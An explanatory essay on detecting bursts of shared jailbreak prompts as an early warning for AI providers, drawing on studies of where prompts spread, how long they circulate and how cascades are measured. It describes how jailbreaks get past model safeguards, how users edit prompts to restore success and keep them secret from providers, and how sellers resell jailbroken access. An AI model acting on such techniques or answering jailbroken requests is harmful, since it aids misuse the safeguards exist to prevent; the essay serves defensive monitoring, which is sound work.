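# Burst Detection as an Early Warning of Spreading Jailbreak Prompts

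## Jailbreak prompts, cascades and bursts

Companies train AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, like those for help making a weapon, and many add filters that screen the models' inputs and outputs. A jailbreak prompt is text written to get a model to answer such a request anyway. People who find one that works often post it on a forum, a chat server or a website that collects prompts, where others copy it, change a few words and repost it.

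Burst detection uses statistical methods to identify when posts of one kind begin to arrive much faster than usual. Related research on information cascades describes how a post passes from person to person and tries to forecast how far it will spread. Together they suggest an early-warning system for jailbreak prompts that monitors the places where people share them, flags a prompt that is starting to spread quickly, and allows action before many people have used it.

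### Why some jailbreaks are worth sharing

The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts that get around a system's safeguards so that it produces harmful content. It defines a safeguard as any protective measure against harm from an AI system, so the term covers both the model's training and the filters around it. The provider, the company that runs the model, largely decides what counts as harmful. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreak prompts as texts that draw out content the provider's usage policy forbids.

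A jailbreak prompt of the kind that people share has two parts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls them the exploit, which is the wording that gets past the safeguards, and the payload, which is the harmful request. In a general-purpose jailbreak (many papers write "universal"), the exploit works with many different payloads, so people who copy it need only replace the request. A single-purpose jailbreak is worded around one particular request and is no use to someone who wants a different one answered.

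Finding a working exploit may take days of trial and error, but later users only have to copy and paste it. Piet and colleagues argue that single-purpose jailbreaks take attackers more effort and so are used less, and they believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are general-purpose. This belief isn't based on a count, and it is subject to selection bias because researchers can't collect one-off tricks that are never posted.

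There is no agreed threshold for how many requests a prompt must unlock to count as a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a working threshold of more than 75% success in at least one of the fields it tests, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's models, sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that the filters were blocking out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

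Publicity also makes a jailbreak more serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, released in July 2026, gives a technique separate scores for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A public technique gets the top score for availability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Posting a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even if the text doesn't change, provided it gives attackers something new.

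### Cascades

A cascade is the set of reposts or copies that desc
end from one original post. Suppose Ana posts a prompt on a social network. Ben, Chloe and Dev repost it directly from Ana. Emil and Farah see Ben's repost and pass it on, and Goran gets it from Emil. This cascade is a tree with Ana at the root, three branches below Ana, two below Ben and one below Emil.

The size of the tree is the number of posts in it, including the root, so this tree has a size of seven. (*Conspiracy vs science* (2020), which builds its trees from comments, also counts the root.) The depth is the number of steps on the longest path from the root. Here that path runs from Ana to Ben to Emil to Goran, so the depth is three. The breadth is the largest number of posts at any one level, which is also three, at the level of Ben, Chloe and Dev. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information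 online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) uses depth and breadth in this sense, along with structural virality, the average distance between any two posts in the tree. Ana's cascade has a structural virality of 2.19 steps. It would be 1.71 if all six others had reposted Ana directly, and 2.67 if the prompt had passed down a single line of seven people.

A researcher can use the tree's shape to infer how the text travelled. In a broad, shallow tree, most people got the text from the original post, perhaps because the poster has a large following. In a deep tree, people passed it from one to another, a pattern that Slaughter and colleagues associate with rumours and viral content. Slaughter and colleagues infer the links in their trees from lists of reposts and of who follows whom. Links between copies of a prompt are harder to infer, because a person who copies text from a forum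 and pastes it into a chat server leaves no repost record.

### Bursts, baseline rates and lead time

A burst is defined by when posts arrive, whereas a cascade is defined by who passed a text to whom. In a burst, posts of one kind arrive clearly faster than their usual rate, called the baseline rate. Five copies in a day is a burst for a prompt that normally appears once a week, but not for one that appears five times every day.

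The idea that a "burst of activity" marks the appearance of a topic goes back at least to Kleinberg (2002), who wanted a better way to organise a huge archive of personal e-mail. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, Kleinberg also described the main difficulty in detecting bursts. Messages come in flurries with pauses between them, so a method that only looks for short gaps will report many meaningless short bursts and split one long burst into several.

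If copies of a prompt arrive independently, at an average of one a day, four or more will arrive on about one day in 53 by chance alone. A monitor (here, whoever runs the warning system) who watches 53 such prompts and treats four or more copies in a day as a burst can therefore expect about one spurious burst a day.

*Self-organization on social media* (2014) uses Kleinberg's method to split a record of posts into baseline periods and burst periods, and describes each burst by its peak and its size, the total number of posts in it. The same measures can describe bursts in a prompt family, a group of near-identical jailbreak prompts that count as versions of one text. If two copies usually appear each day, and then 6, 15, 11 and 5 appear on four successive days, the burst has a size of 37 and peaks on the second day.

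Bursts and cascades do not always coincide. Two people may post the same prompt on two platforms and start two cascades within one burst. A prompt that passes slowly through private groups forms a cascade without a burst.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. Here the event is wide use of the prompt, which somebody has to define, for example as the moment when the thousandth account tries it. Suppose the alarm in the example goes off at the end of the second day, after 21 copies. If the thousandth account tries the prompt at the end of the fifth day, the lead time is three days. If that happened on the second morning, the lead time is negative because the alarm came after the event. The monitor could have raised the alarm a day earlier, on six copies instead of the usual two, but it would then also raise alarms for families whose use rises for a single day and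 then falls back.

### Copies, talk, links and use

All of this assumes that the monitor knows what to count. The obvious candidate is copies, meaning posts that contain all or nearly all of the prompt's text. Outsiders can see many of these copies. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from public Reddit forums and prompt websites, and from Discord, a chat platform whose servers outsiders can read if they have an invitation link. Outsiders can't read private messages or closed groups.

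Talk is whatever people write about a prompt without reproducing it, such as saying that it still works, saying that it has stopped working, or asking for a version for a newer model. How public it is depends on where they write it. Votes also count as talk. On JailbreakChat, a website that collected general-purpose jailbreaks from early 2023, users could vote a prompt up when it worked and down when it did not, and Piet and colleagues use the difference between up and down votes as a sign of each prompt's popularity. But talk also rises for reasons that have little to do with use. For example, a news story about a jailbreak may set off thousands of posts by people who will never try it.

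Links are posts that point to a page containing the text. They are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of readership because one link may bring ten readers or ten thousand. The page's owner can see how many visits it gets, while an outsider usually knows only that the link exists.

The warning concerns use, which happens when someone sends the prompt to a model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, only the provider can see this. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate way to test a jailbreak detector over time would be on providers' own user traffic, but that privacy restrictions rule this out in practice. A provider can study past use only while it keeps the records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, gives research on jailbreaks as a reason for keeping that model's customer data for 30 days, and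 concedes that the policy hurts the company with customers.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own machine, so there may be nobody else who can see the prompts. In its summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

An outsider therefore counts copies, discussions and links to estimate how much a prompt is used. These counts can underestimate use, because one person can send a prompt ten thousand times and post nothing. They can also overestimate it, because a prompt can keep circulating for months after the provider has blocked it.

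Posts are useful even to a provider that can observe use directly, partly because people label them. Shen and colleagues could find candidate prompts by tags such as "Jailbreak", whereas the same text in a provider's traffic is unlabeled and mixed in with ordinary requests. A provider also sees only its own traffic, and a post aimed at a rival's model may alert it to a technique before anyone tries it on other models.

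### The warning chain

The proposed system is a form of what Bengio and colleagues call post-deployment monitoring, which means tracking a model's performance and effects once people are using it. The system runs in seven steps.

1. Collect posts from the places where people share prompts, with the time of each post.
2. Group the copies into prompt families. People edit prompts as they pass them on, and they have a reason to: Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word public prompts to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. Without grouping, forty edited versions look like forty unrelated prompts with one copy each.
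3. Count the new posts in each family by the hour or the day, keeping copies apart from talk and links.
4. Detect a burst by comparing the latest counts with the family's baseline rate. A family that first appeared this morning has no baseline, so the monitor has to borrow one from other families.
5. Forecast growth. Many bursts may die within a day, and an estimate of how large a cascade will become helps the monitor to decide which prompt to look at first.
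6. Check the prompt. Somebody runs it on the current model with several different requests, to find out whether it works and whether it is general-purpose. A popular prompt may turn out to be a dud.
7. Respond. The provider can, for example, train a filter to block the prompt. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though in that case the warning came from the researchers' report and nobody had to count posts.

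Mistakes in one step affect the later steps. If the grouping step splits one family into ten, the monitor gets ten nearly flat counts and no burst to detect.

To be useful, the system as a whole must raise the alarm before a jailbreak prompt is widely used, with few enough false alarms that people keep acting on its warnings. Nobody has published a direct test of this on jailbreak prompts, so any assessment has to rely on evidence about the separate steps.

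Both conditions are hard to meet. Checking a prompt and building a defence take time, and a lead time of one day is little help if the two together take three. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of families monitored. If a monitor checks 400 families once a day, and its detector wrongly reports a burst on 1% of quiet days (its false-alarm rate), it will raise about four false alarms a day, or 28 a week. If one prompt a week takes off and the detector catches it, the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is one in 29.

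## How jailbreak prompts have moved between platforms

A monitor can only give early warning of a jailbreak prompt if people post it somewhere the monitor can read before most of its users find it. The amount of warning depends on where new prompts first appear and how long they take to spread from there. The best measurements date from ChatGPT's first year, and some of the places they cover have since closed.

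### Where prompts appeared in 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets. They picked the sources largely by popularity. To find Discord servers, for example, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 results with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts.

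The final collection had 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Of the jailbreak prompts, 509 came from the websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets. The shares changed during the year. Up to August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for at least 62% of the jailbreak prompts, and at times for all of them. From September, the websites accounted for more than 75%.

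Shen and colleagues interpret this as a change in users' habits, with people starting to package a jailbreak prompt with a model, offer the two on a website as a kind of service, and use Reddit and Discord to promote it. But by September, the only website still supplying prompts was FlowGPT, where users publish and tag them. It supplied 405 of the 509, and the other two sites have no prompts in the data after June. Three of the six Discord servers have none after September. Much of the shift could come from one site growing popular while several older sources stopped supplying prompts.

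### How long prompts took to travel

Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 jailbreak prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. In the larger families, prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and last on websites, with an average lag of 23 days. The earliest large family, built around the "DAN" prompt, first appeared on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord on 9 February, 32 days later.

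One family, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", moved much more slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because people sharing these prompts on Discord asked others not to post them on public platforms, where they might be detected.

Shen and colleagues saw prompts from the family between 3 April and 9 September 2023. Counting from 3 April puts the family's arrival on the websites around 21 July and on Reddit around 23 August. A monitor who read only Reddit would have found it 17 days before its last recorded appearance, after about nine-tenths of the period in which it was observed.

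These lags are the times between first sightings in the sources the researchers chose. A first sighting on Discord followed by one on Reddit doesn't prove that the prompt spread from one to the other, since both posters may have copied it from a third place. The study did not collect posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, or Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, so a prompt that started on either would appear to start wherever the researchers first found it.

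An average of 23 days may also not reflect how long a typical family took. If ten families took 14 days each and an eleventh took 109, the average would be just under 23.

Even a reliable 23-day lag would not give a monitor 23 days of lead time. The monitor has to detect the family first, which uses up some of the lag. Arrival on a website also need not coincide with wide use, since a prompt could have thousands of users on Reddit before anybody copies it to FlowGPT.

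Because the study counts prompts and not reposts, its data can't establish how often that happened or how quickly a prompt spread within one forum, which is where a burst detector would have to work.

The order in which jailbreak prompts reached platforms also changed within the year. Two of the newest large families appeared after May 2023 and only on FlowGPT, so monitoring Reddit and Discord would have given no warning of either.

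### Most families stayed small

About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families involved two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because people share and adapt prompts that work, while prompts that don't catch on soon disappear. This is plausible, but part of the difference arises simply because larger families contain more prompts. A family with two prompts can appear in at most two sources, and each additional prompt is another chance to appear in a new source or on a later date.

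About one in eleven prompt families in the data eventually reached nine prompts. A monitor that raised an alarm about every new family, hoping to catch those that would grow to that size, would therefore have been right about one time in eleven. A burst detector or growth forecast has to do better than that to be worth running.

The larger families are more encouraging because they circulate for longer. If a family circulates for 208 days, a monitor who needs two weeks to recognise it still has more than six months to respond. It is uncertain how far this applies in 2026, because that depends on how fast providers now block widely circulated prompts. Even in 2023, the DAN family stopped spreading in October, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to repeated patching by providers.

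Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept sharing and refining jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, or roughly 250 altogether, which was 18% of all the prompts. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

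A monitor could follow accounts whose earlier prompts spread widely and check each new prompt as soon as it is posted, before any burst appears. But users can easily abandon an account, and this approach would also miss the many prompts from people who post only once.

### After the Reddit ban

Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from three Reddit forums, and more than half came from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had 13,500 members at the time. By December 2025 it had over 229,000. Reddit then banned it, as the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the same day. The notice on the forum's page cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, and one observer said that members had no warning.

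PiunikaWeb also reported that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers, and within hours of the ban it was too early to know where most of the 229,000 members would settle. Other platforms were tightening their rules too. X announced terms of service, effective from 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and let it close violators' accounts. The code-hosting site GitHub was removing collections of jailbreak material.

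Bans like this make monitoring harder even if they reduce sharing. Shen and colleagues could download Reddit posts in bulk from public archives, but they had to find and join Discord servers one at a time. A ban also distorts the counts. If a thousand people leave a Reddit forum and repost their old prompts on Discord, a monitor of Discord will see a large burst even though the prompts and the number of people using them haven't changed.

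By 2026 the activity was spread over more platforms. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, a company that tracks fringe social networks, found that people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They advertise on X, often with links to Discord, though Aliapoulios called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

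If this description is right, Discord is the place to look for early versions of a prompt, and prompts reach X late. IT Brew describes the platforms' roles but doesn't give figures for how long a prompt takes to move from one to the next, so there is no 2026 figure to compare with the 23 days from 2023.

Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* makes the stronger claim that by the time a threat appears on a major platform, people have often been developing it for months in fringe communities that nobody was monitoring. The Anarchy family fits this pattern. But the claim covers online threats of every kind, including harassment and physical attacks. Open Measures also sells access to data from fringe platforms, so it has an interest in readers believing the claim.

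Other researchers have found similar exchanges on the same platforms. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord helping each other get around the filters of chatbots that play characters. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, recorded members of the "sovereign citizen" movement on X and Telegram sharing prompts and links to conversations, and working out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots. A count of copied prompts would miss any that people share through these links.

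### Jailbreaks for sale

People also trade jailbreaks on criminal forums and Telegram. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes a year of monitoring by the security company Bitsight, from July 2025 to July 2026. Bitsight found jailbreak activity on forums, on GitHub, in Telegram channels, in direct messages and in conversations that resembled a marketplace. It also found users moving from fixed prompts to other techniques. A prompt-counting system looks for fixed text that many people copy, so this trend would make such a system less useful even if it could read every channel.

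Interest in a new model can appear on these forums almost immediately. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a user announced the release on a Russian-language forum the next day, according to *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) by the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox. The report, dated a week after the release, also describes discussions of alleged jailbreaks for Fable 5 and offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for other Claude models.

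An advertisement for an alleged jailbreak shows that somebody hopes to sell one, but the seller may not have one that works. ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify its information independently, and Stevens recalls that much of the early material in circulation was unverified and often didn't work. Sellers also have a reason to repeat their advertisements whether or not anyone is buying. A burst of advertisements is therefore weaker evidence of use than a burst of copies, because everyone who posts a copy at least has the text.

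Some sellers offer services built on jailbroken models instead of the prompts themselves. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking seller built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a subscription chatbot for criminals that, according to the research group ThreatDown, resells jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok. The service has a public price list, and anyone can find it through Google.

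Customers of services like these send requests to the seller's system and never see the jailbreak prompt. The seller wants to keep the prompt secret, since a customer who had it could stop paying and a provider that had it could block it. One prompt could then serve thousands of people without appearing in public. The provider might still notice the traffic, but someone monitoring posts would see only the advertisements.

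Other customers may be giving up jailbreaks. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found a seller on a hacking forum offering subscriptions to an uncensored AI service capable of writing malware. Someone who can subscribe to such a service has less need of a jailbreak for a mainstream model.

Public sources still matter to attackers. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models, some of the jailbreaks that worked used building blocks from public forums and code repositories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find such material in about fifteen minutes with a Google search. A monitor who reads the same forums could find it too. But an attacker who combines parts from several posts produces a text that doesn't closely match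 any of them, so a count of near-identical copies would miss it.

### What records of use add

All of this evidence concerns what people post or sell. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied use instead, combining six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations with AI models. Most of the conversations came from general users, and the rest came from hacking-conference events and a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

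To find jailbreaks among the conversations, the researchers used software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. They counted a conversation as a failed jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if the model's side was toxic too. This gave 73,941 failures and 36,288 successes, together about 5% of all conversations.

Creo and colleagues judged conversations by their content because users' intentions are hard to measure in such data. Their method counts a user who swears at a chatbot as attempting a jailbreak, but misses a polite request for help with a weapon, even one that uses a well-known jailbreak prompt. The conversations they count therefore overlap only partly with those that use shared jailbreak prompts, and their results don't show that a third of jailbreak prompts work.

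Only one of the datasets Creo and colleagues studied, with about 990,000 conversations, had dates over a long enough period to show changes over time. In it, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level from month to month, while the toxicity of the models' replies fell modestly in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen reply from after the change was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. They attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

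People were still posting variants of the DAN prompt that same month, and they continued until October. The two datasets don't show whether the June updates blocked DAN in particular, so people may or may not have been sharing a blocked prompt.

Totals like these are too coarse to reveal the spread of a single prompt. Suppose 5% of a month's conversations count as jailbreak attempts, and a new prompt then adds one extra attempt per thousand conversations. The share rises only to 5.1%, but for a service with a hundred million conversations a month, that increase means 100,000 uses of one jailbreak. Somebody would have to search the conversations for the prompt's text to detect it. Creo and colleagues did not match conversations with shared prompts, so their work can't show how soon people start using a prompt after it is posted, which is the most important quantity for an early-warning system.

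Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts in their data differed very little from ordinary conversations on a dozen measures of complexity, including vocabulary and predictability. They infer that ordinary users seldom invent sophisticated jailbreaks, but they worry that researchers or other experts might, and that laypeople would then copy them. If so, copying would turn an expert's discovery into a widespread problem, and posts are one of the few places where outsiders could see it spread.

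Logs from attackers' machines are a newer kind of record and come closer to serious misuse. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, recovered from machines where attackers were running AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. These logs show what attackers typed, even if no one ever posted it. They cover only the attackers whose logs Talos obtained, so they can't show how common a given prompt is.

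## How sharing a prompt differs from spreading a rumour

Most research on cascades deals with news, pictures and videos on Twitter (now X), where reposting takes one tap and leaves a record. A warning system built on that research will work for jailbreak prompts only if people share them in a similar way. The data Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 don't cover reposts, so any comparison has to combine their findings with a few later cases and reasoning about what people gain by sharing a prompt.

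### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known study of rumour cascades is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They tried to collect every Twitter cascade between 2006 and 2017 about a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They searched for replies that linked to a fact-check, identified the post that each reply answered, and collected all its retweets. They found about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people posted more than 4.5 million times. The cascades concerned about 2,400 stories, according to Science News, so the average story had more than 50 separate cascades.

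False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a cascade depth of ten. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

Large followings don't explain the difference, because the accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average. After adjusting for followers, activity, account age and verification, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Novelty is one possible reason, though they don't claim that it causes retweeting. They compared the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the posts those users had seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumours differed more from those posts than true ones did.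 Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust.

Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, and their choices could have skewed the sample. To test this, three students judged the truth of rumours in another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical.

The pattern may not hold outside Twitter. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers in the Diffusion of Vaccine Misinformation* (2025) reports that on a Taiwanese online forum, threads with true information averaged 2.39 reposts and threads with misinformation averaged 2.33, a difference well within chance. People share many jailbreak prompts on forums too, so results from Twitter need some caution even apart from the differences between prompts and rumours.

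### Size and shape

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed structural virality, the average distance between posts, as a way to tell broad trees from deep ones. For a tree T with n posts, it is:

ν(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the number of steps on the shortest path between posts i and j. If everyone reposts the original directly, the formula gives 2 − 2/n, which is always below 2 and equals 1.98 for a tree of 100 posts. If the posts form a single line, it gives (n + 1)/3, or about 33.7 for 100 posts.

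Goel and colleagues measured the structural virality of about a billion cascades of links to videos, pictures, news stories and petitions shared on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Among pictures and videos with 10,000 posts or more, the median structural virality was below 3, so even the most popular ones mostly spread through a few large broadcasts. Petitions were more viral, with a median between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because few accounts with huge followings post petitions. The same might be true of jailbreak prompts, but nobody has measured it.

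A count of posts over time doesn't show the shape of the tree. Goel and colleagues plotted the growth of a sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 posts each. The curves for the least viral and the most viral cascades were almost indistinguishable. A monitor who detects a burst therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether one popular account caused it or many people passed the text along.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, asked whether false news spreads in a different pattern from true news or just produces larger cascades, which tend to be deeper and broader anyway. They compared true and false cascades of the same size from the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, and almost all the structural differences disappeared. As Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) explains,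 if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, it was impossible to tell them apart by their cascades. The differences between petitions, news, pictures and videos remained when their cascades were matched by size in the same way.

Juul and Ugander conclude that false news differs from true news mainly in how infectious it is. In a simple model, a moderate difference in people's willingness to repost is enough to produce much deeper trees. Suppose the branching factor, the average number of further posts that one post directly causes, is the same at every step. With a branching factor of 0.4, the average cascade has 1.67 posts. Raising the factor by 70%, to 0.68, less than doubles the average, to 3.13, but it multiplies the expected number of posts ten steps from the root by 1.7¹⁰, or about 200.

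Another reason not to rely on a cascade's shape is that Twitter's records credit every retweet to the original post, so researchers have to infer who got a story from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the cascades from Vosoughi and colleagues on different assumptions, giving more weight to accounts with many followers or to recent posts. For cascades of about 100 posts or more, the old and new trees shared less than 20% of their combined links. The number of posts and their times are the same in every version, so size and speed are safer measures than depth.

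When people share a prompt, the cascade may not be visible. Under the definition that Vosoughi and colleagues use, ten people who tweet the same claim separately, with no retweets, start ten cascades of one post each. Ten people who paste a prompt into ten forum threads look the same in the records, even if each copied it from the previous person. Counting all ten as new copies from one prompt family could reveal a burst that a monitor would miss by following each cascade separately, because none of the cascades would appear to grow.

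### Users can test a prompt

Someone who finds a jailbreak prompt can paste it into a chatbot and see within a minute whether the model answers, whereas someone who reads a rumour about a distant explosion usually has no quick way to check it. If people repost mainly the prompts that pass this test, prompts that fail should stop spreading early.

There is some evidence that jailbreak prompts spread because they work. Shen and colleagues found that comments under posts sharing these prompts often discuss whether the prompt works. They also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on GPT-3.5, and on average the model answered 68.5% of the forbidden questions. These widely shared prompts often worked, but this doesn't prove that's why they spread.

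Quick tests can also mislead. GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the same questions without a jailbreak prompt, so a user who tested a useless prompt on one of those would think it had worked. Even experts can disagree about whether a jailbreak works. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic disputed that the examples showed a real bypass of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

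As a result, prompts that don't work probably produce smaller bursts or none. That would help a monitor, because more of the remaining bursts would involve prompts worth worrying about. This is an inference, and confirming it would require comparing how often people repost working and failing prompts.

Copying and testing a prompt also takes more effort than tapping a button. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examines 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, from pictures that people reshared with one tap to the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves, posted the video and nominated others. Cascades that took more effort to join spread more slowly. By the same logic, a burst of prompt copies should build later and more gradually than a burst of retweets, which would give a monitor more time. But using a prompt takes less effort than reposting it, since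 a person can paste it into a chatbot without posting anything. Use could therefore rise quickly while the number of copies is still rising slowly.

### Publicity can use a prompt up

Attention generally helps a rumour spread, because each new reader may pass it on. Attention is riskier for a jailbreak prompt, because a new reader may work for the provider. Anyone who wants to keep using a prompt has a reason to keep it quiet, as the people on Discord did when they asked others not to repost theirs.

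Providers can make many prompts nearly useless at once. When Shen and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts had a success rate below 10%. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. People who have a working prompt therefore have reason to fear that it will stop working, but the result doesn't show that publicity led OpenAI to act against any particular prompt.

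Some organisations collect jailbreaks without publishing them. 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it held 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 while Pliny's jailbreak was getting all the attention. The post promotes 0DIN's services, so the company has an interest in the comparison. If the number is right, a monitor of public posts would have missed at least 11 working jailbreaks for that one model.

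Secrecy delays a public burst or prevents it. It may also affect which prompts people eventually post. Someone who expects a patch soon loses little by publishing, so some prompts may appear in public only after most of their useful life has passed. How often this happens is unknown and can't be determined from public posts, since they don't include the prompts that stayed secret.

### People edit prompts so that they keep working

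Rumours change as people retell them, and researchers have measured similar changes in other copied texts. Unlike people retelling a rumour, people who edit a jailbreak prompt can test each version and keep the one that works best.

Small edits can make a jailbreak prompt work much better. The most effective jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT succeeded 47.7% of the time. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. The researchers made these edits themselves, so the result shows that editing can restore a prompt's effectiveness, but not how often users manage to do so.

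Shen and colleagues also found signs that users responded to updates to ChatGPT. The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a word), about one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. People may have added text to get around these safeguards. But from September most of the prompts in the collection came from FlowGPT, so the later peaks may partly reflect what people posted on that site.

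If a monitor counts only exact copies of a prompt, users' edits make bursts look smaller, and a burst can seem to end when users have only switched to a new version. A monitor who groups the versions correctly might see a series of bursts, with a quiet period after each patch. An early burst could then serve as a warning of later ones, which a single rumour cascade usually does not.

### Prompts wait in collections

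Most rumour cascades end within days. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021) reports that cascades lasted about 150 hours on average for false rumours and 72 hours for true ones. The larger prompt families that Shen and colleagues studied lasted 208 days on average. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a family can include many cascades, and a rumour can return in a new cascade months later. Still, prompts do remain available and effective for a long time. Shen and colleagues identified five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

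A prompt does its harm when somebody uses it, which may be long after anyone last posted it. A rumour has its effect when people read it, and on a social network they mostly read it because somebody has just posted it. Suppose a prompt has been on a collection site for three months, and ten people a day copy it into a chatbot. A popular video then mentions the site, and for a week 2,000 people a day do the same. Use has risen 200-fold, but the number of posts containing the prompt hasn't changed.

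In a case like this there is no burst to detect, so a better detector would not help. The monitor would need the site's visitor numbers or the provider's records of use. The collections are well documented, but the share of jailbreak use that begins with a visit to one is not, so nobody knows how many rises in use a count of posts would miss.

### New models revive old prompts

The release of a new model gives people a reason to try every jailbreak prompt they have saved. 0DIN does this systematically by running a stored catalogue of attacks against each new model. It found 130 that worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The true figure for Fable 5 may be higher, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. The trend suggests old jailbreaks are becoming less useful, but some still worked on the newest model.

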